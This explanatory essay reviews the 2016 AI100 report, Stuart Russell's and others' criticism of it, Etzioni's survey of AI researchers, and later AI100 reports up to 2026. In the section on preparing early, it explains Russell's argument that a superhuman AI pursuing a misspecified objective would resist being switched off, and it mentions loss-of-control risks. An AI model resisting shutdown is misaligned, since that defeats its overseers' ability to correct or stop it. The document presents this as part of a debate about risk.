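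Freeways have been particularly difficult. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in California in November 2025, after years of testing. It paused the service nationwide in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones, and began gradually restoring it in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company again stopped freeway rides nationwide.

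Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents and that its cars hit nothing. In 2016, the panel wrote that self-driving cars might have accidents less often than human drivers, but that their accidents would attract more attention (page 42). It also wrote that nobody yet knew how much better the cars would have to be before the public accepted them (page 20). In 2026, Reimer said that for the service to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer".

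## What did critics say, and how were they answered?

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the AI100 panel's statement that a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible. He quoted it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. As far as he knew, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He found it strange that they would say so while the field was advancing quickly, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

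His main complaint was that the panel gave no argument or evidence, and he doubted that there could be any. The brain is a physical object, so anyone who thinks nothing can surpass it has to show that no other arrangement of atoms would do better.

Russell suspected that the real reason was tribalism, with researchers uniting to defend their field because they felt critics were attacking it. He thought this was an odd way to defend AI, since human-level AI is one of the field's long-term goals and the defence amounts to promising that the field will fail to reach it.

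### The case for preparing early

Russell cared about the sentence because of how he thinks AI could go wrong. In what he calls the "standard model" of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. But people cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out. A machine with superhuman abilities could then do enormous damage without malice. It would also try to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve its objective once off.

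Some researchers accept that such machines are possible but think they are too far away to worry about. Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody knows how long the work would take.

The analogy is imperfect because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody can calculate when superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking) will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Early work may also not suit the systems that are eventually built. In 2016, nobody could have tested safeguards on the general-purpose models of 2026. But an uncertain date is also a reason to start early, because the danger may come sooner than people expect. Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI science fiction in 2018, and hundreds of millions of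 people were using it a few years later.

Russell also criticised two of the 17 panelists by name for remarks made outside the report. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that a program could not be smart enough to subvert society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell answered that the machine might understand those problems and still ignore them, because its objective did not include avoiding them. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had compared the fear of AI to weavers' fear of mechanical looms. Russell pointed out that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky had all raised concerns, and that nobody could call them unqualified to discuss AI.

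Brooks at least gave a reason for calm, and the panel could have included a similar one in its report. But his argument is about whether a superhuman machine would be dangerous, so it doesn't support the claim that such a machine is probably impossible.

### Did Russell read the sentence fairly?

Russell read the sentence more broadly than its wording requires, since the panel may have meant only the robots in films. When he described the panel's view, he left out "probably" and added a reference to human-level AI.

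If the AI100 panel meant all superhuman AI, its own comparison of a calculator with a human brain counts against its claim, because it treated the difference as one of degree. The panel said this view gives "no special status to the human brain" (page 13). It also noted that some systems, such as those that schedule thousands of flights a day at an airport, already exceeded human intelligence, at least in speed.

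The panelists wrote on page 12 that intelligence has many dimensions. They might have replied that "superhuman" therefore has no clear meaning, as Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued. Russell replied to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. A machine would not have to beat people at everything to be dangerous to them.

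A difference of degree can also be too large to overcome in practice. The panel could have argued that a machine as versatile as a person would cost too much or take centuries to build, but it didn't, so Russell was right that the broad claim had no support. The narrow claim about film robots is reasonable, but readers can learn very little from it about the risk from AI.

There is less evidence for tribalism. Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that the report was meant to replace ideas from science fiction with a realistic basis for discussion, which would explain the contrast with films. But the same paragraph of the report is strikingly favourable to AI. The panelists wrote that AI was changing daily life "almost entirely" in ways that improve health, safety and productivity.

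### Etzioni's survey of AI researchers

Russell had already argued with Etzioni in the autumn of 2016, but over an article Etzioni published in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September, not over the AI100 report, which had come out about three weeks earlier.

Etzioni criticized the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had drawn wide attention to the risk. He complained that Bostrom relied on surveys of researchers to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and offered his own survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions to AI. The only question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, and it included Bostrom's definition of the term. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

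| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied that the survey had not asked about threats. A researcher can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still worry about it now. Russell was an example, since he had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey himself. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the two wrote that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

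They added that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked researchers about danger. He had surveyed the 100 most cited people in the field, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic for humanity. Bostrom's argument also didn't depend on superintelligence being close. He had written that nobody could predict its date with any precision, and he thought the researchers he surveyed had put too little probability on later dates.

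Dafoe and Russell also warned against assuming that a powerful technology will never arrive. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A leading expert can be badly wrong about his own field, though one case doesn't show how often that happens.

In a friendly reply on 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that scientists should judge the risk from data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On their other differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not answer the objection that his survey had included no questions about danger, and unless that objection is answered, his conclusion does not follow.

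The survey still helps in judging the report's sentence about superhuman robots. Three quarters of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. If the panel meant that superhuman AI of any kind was probably impossible, only a quarter of those Fellows clearly shared its view. More than half of the Fellows did not reply, so the proportion among all Fellows could be different.

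### Who was on the panel, and what it left out

Critics also complained about the breadth of the panel and its report. In the preface, which Grosz signed as chair, the Standing Committee wrote that the panelists represented "diverse specialties and geographic regions, genders, and career stages". Two years later, she and Stone conceded that the panel was less varied than they had wanted and that some readers had noticed.

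Fourteen of the 17 panelists worked at American institutions, and the other three worked in Canada, India and Israel. This did limited harm because the report was about North American cities. The panel's narrow range of disciplines was a more serious problem, because much of the report concerns work, policing, poverty and law, and few panelists specialised in those subjects. By 2018 the Standing Committee had added members from the social sciences and humanities and was designing a more inclusive process for later reports.

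The focus on city life also kept military uses of AI out of the report. The committee wrote in the preface that it did not mean to play down military developments that could be destabilising, and Grosz and Stone expected later panels to take up the subject. But the committee itself had chosen that focus. The omission also weakens the report's best-known conclusion, that AI posed no imminent threat to humankind, because the panel did not examine weapons.

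Some of the report's treatment of social harms was also thin. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, had published the essay "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" in *The New York Times* that June, but the panel cited it only in a footnote to a warning about poorly informed regulation (page 10). The panelists complained about how films portray AI, but they used *Minority Report* to introduce the danger that predictive policing might target innocent people. When Grosz and Stone repeated that passage in 2018, they added a reference to journalism by ProPublica.

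Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics who sat on the next panel, said that the first report "treated risks and challenges only briefly". Her comment appeared in *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* (2021), the Schwartz Reisman Institute's announcement of the second report. She directed the Toronto institute, so she had a reason to stress the contrast between the reports. Her description fits the first report's treatment of loss of control, which is only a few sentences long. It is less fair to that report's discussion of bias, surveillance, liability and work, and the section on public policy alone runs to eight pages.

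Grosz and Stone defended the panel's decision to give extreme views little weight and wrote that the report focused on specialised AI because general intelligence was "much further from realization". Russell meant his asteroid analogy to counter this reasoning, since a distant danger may still need early work.

They also cited the philosopher J. Moor, who observed that people in ethical arguments usually agree about values and disagree about facts. On this view, AI experts can help the public by supplying the facts. That works well for a question such as how accurately a program recognises speech, but less well for superintelligence, because the experts disagreed among themselves, as the replies to Etzioni's survey had shown months before the report came out. The panel gave little weight to views it considered extreme, which may have spared its readers some hype but also left them unaware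 of a real disagreement in the field. Even a page explaining the worry and the panel's reasons for doubting it would have answered much of Russell's criticism.

### How AI100's approach to risk changed

AI100 published its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, in September 2021. Michael Littman chaired a new panel of 17, and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the only member of the first panel to return. The new panel looked at the whole world instead of North American cities. Hadfield described "much greater concern" about risks as a key change from 2016. In *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils*, Stanford HAI, the institute that runs AI100, emphasised AI's everyday uses and its abuse.

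The second report also introduced 12 standing questions, which later panels answer again so readers can follow changes over time. One is about the prospects for more general AI, and another is about the most pressing dangers. The first panel's instructions had not required it to discuss either subject.

A larger change came in 2024 with *Now, Later, and Lasting*, a short paper by Eric Horvitz, Vincent Conitzer, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone. Horvitz had founded AI100, Conitzer chaired its Standing Committee, McIlraith was about to succeed him, and Stone had chaired both the committee and the 2016 panel. They listed ten priorities for AI research and policy, and wrote that short-term and long-term effects were both critically important, despite a growing divide in the field over which to focus on.

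The tenth priority is to study possible catastrophes, such as people using AI to design fast-spreading pathogens, or "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". The authors wanted researchers to simulate such threats, build in safeguards and keep watch for problems. They also called for laws to stop companies from deploying powerful AI systems that do not meet standards of due diligence.

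The 2016 panel preferred to regulate AI by sector. A law about "powerful AI systems" would instead apply to a model because of what it can do, regardless of how it is used. The paper also calls for research into sudden advances in AI's abilities, whereas the 2016 panel had mostly expected gradual progress.

Stone's name on both documents does not prove he changed his mind. The 2016 report is a collective text, and someone can believe that a catastrophe is not imminent and still want to prevent one. Horvitz and colleagues did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or discuss whether the first panel had been wrong. They wrote as a founder and leaders of AI100, but the paper is not one of its official reports.

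Grosz, Parkes and Tambe did not sign the paper, so it is not evidence of their views. Parkes and Tambe's 2026 work on aligning language models shows an interest in controlling how AI behaves, but not how likely either of them thinks a catastrophe is. Grosz made her remark about science fiction in 2018, before today's general-purpose models, and her view may have changed.

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired its panel of 12, which included Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh, who had also served in 2021. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) quoted Wooldridge as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality".

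According to Smith, one of the new report's 12 main findings is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The first panel had used the comparison with fiction to reassure readers. The new panel also named cybersecurity as an area where powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm. It discussed military AI, which the first panel had left out, and described it as a transformative force in active conflicts.

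Wooldridge presented the findings at Stanford on 18 November. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announced his talk, said it would look back at the 2021 panel's predictions. The announcement also included the question of why people in the field had underestimated how much AI would improve through scaling (using ever more data and computing power).

The 2026 panel thinks scaling is now running into limits. Constantin reported that the panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. The first panel had made a similar forecast about deep learning that turned out to be wrong. The new panel was more cautious about its foresight, writing that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.
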